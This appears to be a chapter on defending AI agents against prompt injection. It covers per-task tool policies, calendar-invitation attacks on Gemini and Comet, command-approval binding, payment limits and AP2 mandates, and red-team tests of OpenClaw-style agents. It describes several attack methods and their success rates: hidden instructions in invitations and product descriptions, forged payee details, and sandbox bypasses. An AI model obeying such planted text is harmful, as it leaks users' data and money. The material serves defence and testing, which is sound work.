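Fixed rules suit an assistant that always does the same job. An assistant that takes varied requests needs to send email when an employee asks it to update a colleague, but not when the employee asks it to summarize unread messages. If the policy always permits sending, an attacker can use that permission while the assistant is summarizing.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having a language model write a new policy for each task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. "Forbid" rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

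In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email, the kind of open-ended request that CaMeL cannot plan in advance. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the latest 20 messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the 20 messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent posts the summary as planned.

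The policy-writing model also reads untrusted text, and a hidden instruction might lead it to propose a rule that permits the attack. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver, a program that can prove or refute logical statements of this kind. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

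meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Only 6% of the policy updates in their main test needed approval.

The latest version of the paper gives these attack success rates (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal). AgentDojo is the test that the developers of Fides also used, and ASB is a similar test with ten kinds of agent.

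| Test and model | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. The two models newer than GPT-4o resisted most attacks without help, so a company using a current model would probably see a smaller absolute gain.

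For their main results, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model writes policies, and monotonic confinement contributed nothing. Even the first policy for each task, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed every expansion, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never let an agent send money to an unrestricted list of recipients.

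Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. If an employee asks the assistant to invite a supplier to a meeting, the policy has to let the assistant write a description, and hidden text in the supplier's last email could get the assistant to include a rival's price. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result might loosen a policy during an update. The solver prevents this loosening only if the person asked to approve the update rejects it.

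### Attacks through invitations

An agent with access to a calendar has everything an attacker needs to steal confidential information, even though a calendar seems harmless next to a bank account. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can usually send an invitation, and its text enters the agent's message list when the employee asks what is on today. The descriptions of other events may contain a price, a dial-in code or the name of a job candidate, and adding an outsider as a guest sends that person the details.

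A company's email filter may not keep malicious invitations off the calendar. In October, Zorz (2026) reported in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that email security companies were seeing a sharp rise in these invitations, which can remain on the calendar after the filter has quarantined the email that brought them. The warning is not specific to agents, but an assistant with access to the calendar can read the invitations too.

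*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, a laptop and less than a day of preparation. The attack then took effect when the victim made a routine request, such as asking the assistant to read out new mail. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, reports 14 scenarios, including lasting changes to the assistant's memory. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the demonstrations included stealing email and controlling smart-home devices, and Google says it has fixed the flaw.

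Five months later, the security company Miggo found another way to attack Gemini through a calendar invitation. Its researchers hid instructions in the invitation's description. When the user later asked a routine question about their schedule, Gemini created a new event and put a summary of private meetings in its description. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) explains that in many company set-ups, the event's participants could read that summary. Google had added defences after the earlier attack and used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but the instructions looked harmless enough to pass. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes this flaw as mitigated too.

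In a case from March 2026, the security company Zenity Labs used calendar invitations to take over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. The agent could then send out files from the user's computer and steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. Perplexity released patches, but default settings leave some weaknesses in place, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026).

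None of these attacks targeted OpenClaw, but an OpenClaw agent with access to a calendar receives the same kind of text. Google's experience suggests that a company can't rely on recognising malicious wording, because the next attacker will use different words. The Miggo attack still had to make an ordinary call to create an event, and code can inspect that call no matter how innocent the invitation looks.

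### Sample rules for a calendar

Suppose the finance assistant keeps track of deliveries and arranges times with the warehouse and with suppliers. Its rules could look like this, with "deny" taking precedence wherever two entries overlap:

| Operation | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The deliveries calendar, and free or busy times elsewhere | Details of the employee's other events | The text of an outsider's invitation that the employee has not accepted |
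| Create or change | Events that only the employee can see | Events that other people in the company can see | Events that the public can see |
| Invite | Warehouse staff, with a description made from a fixed form | Any other guest, or any free text | More than ten outside guests in one day |
| Delete | Events without guests that the assistant created | Any other single event | A whole series or calendar |

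The calendar service can't enforce most of these rules because its token scopes are too coarse. Anthropic uses a simpler version in its own apps. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, a user always allows the model to read the calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. This arrangement is easy to understand, but it leaves reading unrestricted, and every published attack above began with an assistant reading something.

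The "deny" entry for reading targets those attacks. The assistant would see that the employee has an unanswered invitation for Thursday at ten, but would not see its title or description. An attacker could still send an invitation plausible enough for the employee to accept.

The rules for creating events depend on who can see the event, because the event in the Miggo attack leaked information without the attacker having to appear as a new guest. This check is harder to write because a call to update an event may contain only the event's ID and a new description, so the code has to look up the guest list and the calendar's sharing settings before deciding. Progent's rules cover only a tool's name and arguments. OAP's rules can't look anything up either, so the program that calls OAP would have to supply the guest list as part of the context.

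Code can check the order number, date and loading bay fields in the fixed form for warehouse invitations. A person has to review free text, since no simple rule can tell a harmless note from a paraphrased contract. Data labels could help by showing whether the text draws on a confidential file.

Checks that judge each call separately can also miss a leak that takes two steps. The assistant might copy a contract price into a private event's description on Monday, which the rules allow, then on Friday ask to invite the supplier to that event. The employee who approves the invitation will be thinking about the guest, not the description. The approval request should therefore show everything the guest will receive, and ordinary code should assemble it from the event, because a summary by the model could leave out the price.

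### Tying an approval to one action

An approval is only useful if the action that runs is the one the person saw. OpenClaw enforces this for commands that the agent runs on a real machine outside the sandbox. Approvals are off by default, but an administrator can require them for every command or only for commands that use programs not on the permitted list.

Suppose the agent asks to run a script called "sync_deliveries.py", which updates the calendar. OpenClaw records the exact command with its arguments, the folder it will run in, the environment settings and a hash of the script's contents. It then sends the request to the employee, who can answer in a chat app. An employee in a meeting may take an hour to answer, and a malicious skill could replace the script in that time. If the employee agrees, OpenClaw runs the command it recorded and ignores any later edits by the agent. It refuses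 to run the script if the command or folder has changed, or if the script no longer matches its hash.

OpenClaw won't create an approval when it can't tell exactly what to bind it to. This happens with chains of several shell commands, with commands that follow a change of folder, and with scripting languages when it can't identify a single file to check. The restriction will annoy programmers, but an imprecise approval would give the employee false confidence.

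The developers call the binding "best-effort". A script can load a second file that OpenClaw has not checked, and an attacker could change that file instead. The developers also warn that approvals are not a boundary between users, so a company that needs a particular manager's consent can't rely on approvals alone. If the employee chooses "allow always" instead of "allow once", OpenClaw adds the command to the permitted list, so the approval also covers later uses.

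By default, OpenClaw denies a command when it cannot reach an approver, though an administrator can change this fallback. According to GitLab's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026), the fallback in early versions could let through code typed directly into a command after an approval request timed out, even under a strict setting meant to require explicit approval for such code. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this flaw, and according to the current documentation, no fallback setting can relax the approval requirement in these cases.

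OpenClaw's command approvals apply only to commands, so they don't cover calendar changes that the assistant makes through a separate calendar tool. The company needs a plugin to check those calls, for example through the hook that OAP uses.

### How often people say yes

The best measurements of how people handle approvals come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and began paying less attention within weeks. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself, and Anthropic therefore also tested what happens when a command is unsafe.

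A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic published the study to support its move to automated reviewers, in which a second model checks each action. These reviewers catch more than tired people do but, as Willison points out, still miss some dangerous actions.

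A team's approval workload depends mostly on its rules. Suppose ten employees each have an assistant that makes 60 calendar calls a day: 45 look-ups in the deliveries calendar, eight private entries, five invitations and two deletions. If every call needs approval, each employee answers 60 prompts a day and the team answers 600. At ten seconds per prompt, that takes the team 100 minutes a day.

Under the sample rules, look-ups and private entries need no approval. If three of the five invitations go to warehouse staff on the fixed form, and one of the two deletions removes an event without guests that the assistant created, only three calls per employee still need approval. The team then answers 30 prompts a day instead of 600. Anthropic used a different method to cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, putting it in a sandbox and letting it work freely inside.

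Even with fewer prompts, employees who did as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session would still approve five out of six dangerous requests. The company should therefore use "deny" for anything it would never want, such as a public event with a contract price in it, and save "ask" for cases where the employee has information that the code lacks.

People may think more carefully about a whole plan than about a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than safety. The employee also sees the plan before the assistant has read the supplier's email, so they can approve "arrange a delivery time with the supplier" without seeing what will end up in the invitation.

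The wording of an approval prompt also matters, because an accountant can't be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic reached this conclusion about its agent for general office work, and put that agent in a virtual machine with fixed limits instead of relying on such prompts. Calendar requests are easier to put into plain language. Most office staff can judge a request like "Send this event to an address outside the company that you have never written to" if they read it.

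## Payments: limiting what an agent can spend

An employee who approves a bad calendar invitation can withdraw it a minute later. Money may never come back, so a company should know exactly what it is allowing when it gives an agent "payment access". People use the phrase for four different permissions:

| Permission | What the finance assistant could do | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
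| See balances | Read account balances and past payments | Knowledge of what the company pays, to whom and when |
| Prepare a payment | Fill in a transfer that somebody else has to release | Money, if that person releases it without checking |
| Send a payment | Move money without anyone else's help | Money, up to whatever limits apply |
| Change a payee | Replace the account number on file for a supplier | Every later payment to that supplier |

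Permission to change a payee's details is probably the most dangerous one here, although it looks clerical because no money moves. The hidden line in the supplier's invoice is an instruction to make such a change, giving a new account number for all later payments. If the assistant can edit the company's supplier register, it can redirect the 4,800 euros without permission to send money, because an employee will later, in good faith, pay the account listed there. The assistant only needs to see past payments and prepare new ones to do its job.

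### How a payment differs from a file

Each payment has an amount, so a company can decide in advance how many euros it is willing to lose and set its limits to match. This is harder to do for a leaked contract, because nobody can say precisely what the leak costs.

Recovering money is less certain after a bank transfer than after a card payment. A buyer who paid by card can usually dispute the charge through the bank that issued the card. Recovering a bank transfer tends to depend on whether the receiving bank can still freeze the money, and a thief can empty the account within minutes of an instant transfer.

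Contracts and law then determine who bears the loss. Banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, though business customers often have weaker protection than consumers. This rule is hard to apply when an agent is deceived into paying, because the company deliberately gave it the credential it used. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, partly because of this uncertainty. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer and the payment processor among those who might be accountable for a wrong purchase, but does not specify which one would be. Before connecting an agent, a company should ask its bank who would bear such a loss and get the answer in writing.

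### Who enforces each limit

| Control | What it limits | Who can enforce it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | The size of one payment | Bank or card issuer | Several smaller payments |
| Budget | The total in a period | Bank or card issuer | Anything under the total, in every period |
| Payee list | Who can receive money | Bank | Overpaying a real supplier, or paying one twice |
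| Single-use card | One purchase up to a set amount | Card issuer | Wrong goods, or none |
| Separate approver | Whether a prepared payment goes out | Bank, through two logins | Whatever the approver fails to notice |
| Payment mandate | Purchases within limits that a user signed | The parties that handle the payment | Bad limits that the user signed |

A plugin in OpenClaw could also count payments, but an attacker who takes over the gateway can switch the plugin off. The attacker can't switch off the bank's own count, but can still get around the bank's limit if the agent's login can raise it.

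Some providers give each payee a separate budget, so every new payee raises the total an agent can spend. With a budget of 1,000 euros each, ten suppliers allow 10,000 euros of spending. Dakota, whose payment service lets customers write such rules for agents, therefore requires an overall limit before anyone can add a payee. It also treats replacing one payee with another as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

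A payee list should match account numbers as well as names, since the forger in the invoice example uses the real supplier's name. Lists also work poorly for online marketplaces. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one marketplace identity can hide the seller who set the price and supplies the goods, so a company that lists the marketplace has in effect listed every seller on it.

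A virtual card is a card number that the issuer creates for one purchase or one seller, with its own spending limit. A thief who copies a single-use number after the purchase can't spend with it. Shops need no special support for agents, so this is the easiest control for a company that runs its own OpenClaw installation. But many suppliers accept only bank transfers, and the card issuer doesn't check whether the agent bought the right goods.

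Accounts departments have long had one person prepare a payment and another release it. An agent fits this arrangement if it prepares payments under its own bank login and an employee releases them under a login the agent can't use. The separation disappears if the agent controls a browser in which that employee is signed in to the bank. The employee should also check the account number against the supplier register, not the invoice.

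### The most a company can lose

These limits let a company calculate its worst case. Let B be the budget per period, and n the number of periods in which the agent can still pay, from the first fraudulent payment until somebody revokes its access. Then

loss ≤ B × n.

If an agent can spend at most 500 euros per payment and 2,000 euros a day, and the company takes three days to detect fraud and revoke access, the loss is at most 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 euros. The per-payment limit doesn't change this total, but an attacker needs at least twelve payments instead of three to take the full amount, which gives the company more chances to notice.

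The most important assumption is that somebody outside the agent, such as the bank, enforces the budget. The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as a company card saved in its browser. Other assumptions are easier to overlook:

- The budget covers all payees and all agents together. Ten assistants with 2,000 euros a day each could lose 60,000 euros in three days.
- Three days means three budget periods. If the budget resets at midnight, an attack from Monday noon to Thursday noon touches four periods and can cost 8,000 euros. A limit on any 24-hour stretch avoids this.
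- Revoking access also cancels payments that are waiting to go out. Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the budget of the period in which it falls due, so under rules like these a deceived agent could commit next month's budget today.
- Somebody really does notice within three days. If the company learns of the fraud only when an unpaid supplier complains after two weeks, the bound rises to 28,000 euros.

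The limits in this example would also stop the assistant from doing useful work. The genuine invoice is for 4,800 euros, almost ten times the cap, so the bank would refuse the payment and an employee would have to make it. Raising both the cap and the daily budget to 5,000 euros would let the invoice through but also raise the three-day bound to 15,000 euros.

The low cap also doesn't fully protect the 4,800 euros. A deceived assistant could pay the forger in ten instalments of 480 euros, four on each of the first two days and two on the third, without breaking either limit. A payee list would stop all ten, because the forger's account isn't on it. For a company with regular suppliers, a payee list that the agent cannot edit is more useful than a low cap. It also makes higher limits reasonable for those suppliers, since a real supplier will usually return or credit an overpayment.

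### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It can restrict the agent's spending to a particular kind of purchase, which fixed limits at the bank don't do.

Suppose an employee wants the assistant to reorder packing boxes from supplier A's web shop whenever stock runs low. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the procedure for a purchase when the user is absent:

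1. The assistant drafts two open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. The checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom.
2. The trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the limits to the employee. The employee confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. They name the assistant's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
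3. Weeks later, the assistant fills a cart. The shop signs the resulting order, including its contents and price.
4. The assistant signs two closed mandates for this one order. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed order, so nobody can attach them to a different one.
5. The credential provider, for instance a digital wallet that holds the company's card, checks the signatures and compares the payment with every limit in the open payment mandate. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for the order.
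6. The assistant gives the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the order against the limits on what the assistant may buy.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

When the employee is present at the checkout, they sign the closed mandates for the finished order directly, and no open mandates are necessary.

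If the employee allows 500 euros per order and 2,000 euros in total, the limits in the open payment mandate might look like this, using the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and a made-up shop:

```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "supplier_a", "name": "Supplier A",
                  "website": "https://orders.supplier-a.example" }] },
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 50000 },
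  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" },
  { "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 2000.00 }
]
```

An AP2 budget covers all payments under a mandate and never resets, so the company can lose at most 2,000 euros through this mandate, however long the fraud lasts. This limit is tighter than a daily budget, but it holds only if the credential provider keeps a running total of earlier payments. For single-purchase mandates, AP2 makes the agent's side responsible for not signing two overlapping orders, and it permits but does not require the other parties to reject them. A company should ask its provider whether it keeps a running total and rejects overlapping orders.

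The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the largest permitted payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it shows a budget of 1000.00 without specifying cents or whole currency units. If a company entered 200000, in cents, for a budget of 2,000 euros and the provider treated the number as euros, the budget would be a hundred times too large.

AP2 doesn't yet suit the 4,800-euro invoice. It needs a shop that signs an order, but the supplier's invoice arrives by email. Its first version supports payments that the seller collects, such as card payments, but leaves bank transfers for a later version.

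### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe

AP2 has several competitors, but their developers increasingly work together. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced specifications for agent purchases that would draw on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a system for proving what a user authorised. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these specifications as still in development.

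In June, Visa partnered with OpenAI to make it easier for developers and merchants to accept payments that agents start (PYMNTS, *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Three months later, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people were using agents to shop but not yet to pay (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). McInerney has an incentive to promote the market, so his admission is more believable.

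Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenised version of the customer's preferred card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The token is a substitute card number that the network can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. Mastercard also has a partnership with OpenAI, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in November.

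OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published an open specification, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. Stripe issues a token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, much like a single-use card. Stripe now supports other ways for agents to pay. In October 2026 the product-search company Constructor launched a checkout for agents that uses Stripe, according to PYMNTS's *Constructor Teams With Stripe to Debut Agentic Checkout Tool* (2026).

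For a company that runs its own OpenClaw installation, AP2 looks the most open of these schemes. Anyone can implement the published specification, which offers two ways to establish trust. A bank or wallet can issue a credential to the user, who can then use it to authorise many agents. Alternatively, every shop and card provider can decide to trust the organisation that runs the agent. Google can negotiate that trust for its own assistant, but a small company running OpenClaw would struggle to, so the user credential is more realistic.

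UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, applies AP2's mandates only when both the business and the agent's platform support them (*AP2 Mandates*). When Aviv and colleagues studied AP2 in August, they found no complete public deployment to test.

Visa, Mastercard and Stripe can assess one commercial assistant more easily than thousands of OpenClaw installations that owners can modify. A company that runs its own agent therefore may not be able to join their agent payment schemes, but it can give the agent an ordinary virtual card. Business payments may get more attention soon, since PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the card networks as competing to set the rules for them.

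Most agent payment traffic so far seems to use x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) puts x402 far ahead of similar protocols in deployed traffic and lists AP2, Stripe and Amazon's Bedrock among the systems that support it. Under x402, a server answers a request with the web's "payment required" code, and the agent pays to get the result. Open-source agents can use x402 too, but *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrates inexpensive attacks that leave either the seller without payment or the buyer without the service it paid for.

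### Attacks on shopping agents

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that prompt injection cannot be prevented and that any agent could be an attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in mandates to contain the damage. Researchers have since tested how easily planted text can mislead agents that use AP2.

The earliest study, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026), was small. It tested a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. Without an attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so all ten times. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten attempts.

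*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test of AP2's sample software. The test assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who could write anything in a product description.

| Text in the product description | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another user's payment methods | The agent retrieved them, for example the last digits of a card | 45 of 50 (90%) |
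| An instruction to change the order | The signed order had an altered price, an item the user never saw or a wrong total | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| A false claim, such as that the cheaper product was discontinued | The agent recommended the more expensive product | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

These figures come from small, cheap Gemini models that the sample software uses or is moving to. The researchers also rewrote their instructions over three rounds to make them more effective. In the first round, the instructions succeeded 32% of the time for the look-up and 14% for the changed order. A determined merchant could do the same rewriting, but the final figures apply to a practised attacker rather than a typical one.

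The false claim worked on all seventeen Google models tested, between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and larger models were not reliably safer. It worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of cases but on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%, so a model can learn to check such claims instead of accepting them.

The attack also worked on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the researchers' most effective sentence all eight times they pasted it into the chat, but followed it all twelve times it fetched the sentence from a web page. A company that tests its own agent should therefore plant the attack text where the agent will find it rather than type it into the chat.

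The attacker's text in the last row of the table is a false statement about the product, not an instruction. The forged bank details in the supplier's invoice are similar. Training a model to ignore commands in documents doesn't help much when the document just states that the supplier has a new account. In a related test, nearly every model carried false statements about prices and payees into the order, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed them out to the user.

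No real customer lost money in these experiments. Louck and colleagues used 51 fictional users, and Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system. Agents still make so few payments that a short list of real losses wouldn't be very reassuring.

### When the agent was deceived before the user signed

A signature proves that somebody approved a payment, not that the payment was a good idea. Whether a mandate helps after a deception depends on its limits. Louck and colleagues took successful attacks on 27 models and ran AP2's checks for payees and amounts on the results:

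| What the deception changed | Attacks | Effect of the mandate's limits |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient of the money | 634 | A list of allowed payees blocked all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price blocked all of them |
| The contents, with an extra item at the same total | 597 | A ceiling blocked none of them |
| The choice of product, to a more expensive one | 567 | A tight ceiling blocked all of them, but a generous budget would let them through |

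The mandate therefore helps most against the worst outcome, which is money going to a thief. The test ran the checks on recorded orders, not on a live agent working under limits. The limits also work only if someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, and its software treats an empty list as no restriction.

Louck and colleagues propose additional checks that compare the signed order with what the shop displayed. These catch the extra item but not a misleading product choice, since the product and price are real. To catch that too, they have the system ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. In one test, this flagged all 68 manipulated orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that didn't state a budget, but none of the eight that did. An employee who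 states a budget therefore avoids needless questions and limits how much a manipulated order can lose.

These controls don't help if a deceived agent writes the limits. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants to spend no more than $50 on a camera. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. A recent change to the agent's prompt has weakened its rule for warning the user. The agent therefore drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no payee list, and tells the user that both the ceiling and the missing list are normal for a checkout. The user signs, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the payment is within the mandate's limits.

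The demonstration shows that such a chain of errors is possible but doesn't measure how often it would happen. Aviv and colleagues suggest that the trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee list, and reject any ceiling above what the user asked for. These changes are sensible because ordinary code can do all three, provided it gets the original limit from the user rather than the agent.

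A valid mandate could even weaken the company's position in a later dispute. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each party saw, but the protocol doesn't set the rules for settling disputes. If an employee has signed for a payment to the forger, a bank could argue from that signature that the company authorised the payment.

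The same problem would arise if the finance assistant used mandates for supplier invoices. A deceived assistant could propose a payment of 4,800 euros to "Supplier A" with the forger's account number, and the employee would see a familiar name and the right amount. The signing screen would exclude the forged number if it took account numbers only from the company's own register, which the assistant can't edit.

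## What controlled tests have found

Controlled tests let a company find out whether a control works before real money is at stake. Researchers set up an agent with invented accounts and files, attack it and record which attacks succeed. Several teams tested OpenClaw this way in 2026, and three of them also tested NemoClaw. Their results range from total failure to complete protection, partly because a control can "work" in more than one sense.

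### What it means for a control to work

Some controls provide a structural guarantee, meaning they make an attack impossible whatever the model produces, because they remove something the attack needs. For example, an assistant with no access to the bank can't pay a forger, even if the forger deceives it. Testing can disprove such a guarantee with one successful attack but can't prove it, however many attacks fail. The proof has to come from the design, and it depends on assumptions such as the kernel having no exploitable flaws.

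Most controls only make an attack less likely to succeed, and researchers measure them by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than a low rate suggests. If each forged invoice has a 20% chance of success and the attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the attempts are independent.

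A control also has to leave the agent useful. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) defines benign-task utility as the share of harmless tasks that an agent completes without unjustified blocking. The paper's aim is to find the controls that leave the smallest attack surface while keeping this share above a set minimum, because without that minimum the best control would be to switch the agent off.

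*ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of attacks through an agent's memory, shows why a buyer needs to know both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes its own task. One attack, named after the blind-copy field of an email, succeeded in 12 of 15 runs against an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent finished its task in all 15. A defence called ClawGuard stopped every attack, but the agent then finished only nine of its 15 tasks. Another defence, MELON, left the agent nearly as useful as before, but 13 attacks still succeeded.

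An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the configuration, the model and the attacker. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 against several sets of attacks. At most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 40.0% in a newer set called DTap and 64.7% in part of the paper's own set. Fides and Progent also got their good results on AgentDojo, so those results may be a poor guide to how well the two would do against newer attacks.

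Researchers can also miss a failure if they look only at the end of a run. An agent could upload a contract, delete its copy and then write a good summary. For this reason, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeClaw* for recording every step. Their framework is still preliminary, and it is unrelated to the agent called SeClaw in some of the tests below.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tried the same 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four ran on the same open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever possible, reasoning that security shouldn't depend on a user's expertise. OpenClaw therefore ran without a sandbox. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers switched it on because the project's instructions recommend it, so the comparison between those two agents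 is a little uneven.

In 11 of the 16 attacks, someone with permission to message the agent asked it to do something it should not have been able to do. The other five came through skills. The researchers wanted to test the barriers around the model, so they chose attacks that don't depend much on how well a model resists prompt injection.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean copy before every attack. They monitored the agents with eBPF, a Linux feature for observing events inside the kernel. The monitor followed every program the agent started, including those in containers. It could record a forbidden file change as it happened, even if the agent later undid it, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

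An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of up to three trials. For an attack that works with probability p each time, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)³.

An attack that works 30% of the time therefore has a 66% chance of counting as a success, while one that works 25% of the time has a 42% chance of failing all three trials. The study is good at finding vulnerabilities, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed in exploiting them.

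The table gives successful attacks out of those that the researchers could meaningfully try on each agent.

| What the attacks targeted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
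| Limits on web access and messages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw stopped most attacks that had to cross its sandbox boundary but did not stop those that could stay inside it. It prevented attackers from overwriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, reading secrets from its environment and collecting credentials from the user's home folder. The fifth sandbox attack, which extracted the system prompt, succeeded because of what the researchers call a minor mistake.

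Inside the sandbox, one user could read and alter what another had told the agent, one skill could read another skill's data, and a malicious skill could overwrite the agent's memory. Attackers could also delete log entries.

The same pattern appeared in the two network attacks, where NemoClaw blocked the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page but let it send an unauthorised message to a stranger. The message got through because the egress policy had to permit Telegram, which the test agent used for its normal conversations. The finance assistant could leak the contract through the company's own mail server in the same way.

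In three of NemoClaw's 11 failures, one user reached another user's data or contacts through a shared agent. Separate gateways would mostly prevent this. The other eight would still matter for an assistant with a single user. They include memory tampering, which could preserve a forged account number until the next invoice.

The totals are a poor way to rank the agents. They count a leaked system prompt the same as a stolen password, and IronClaw looks better partly because it lacks the features that four of the attacks need. No agent prevented users from reading each other's data or blocked the unauthorised message.

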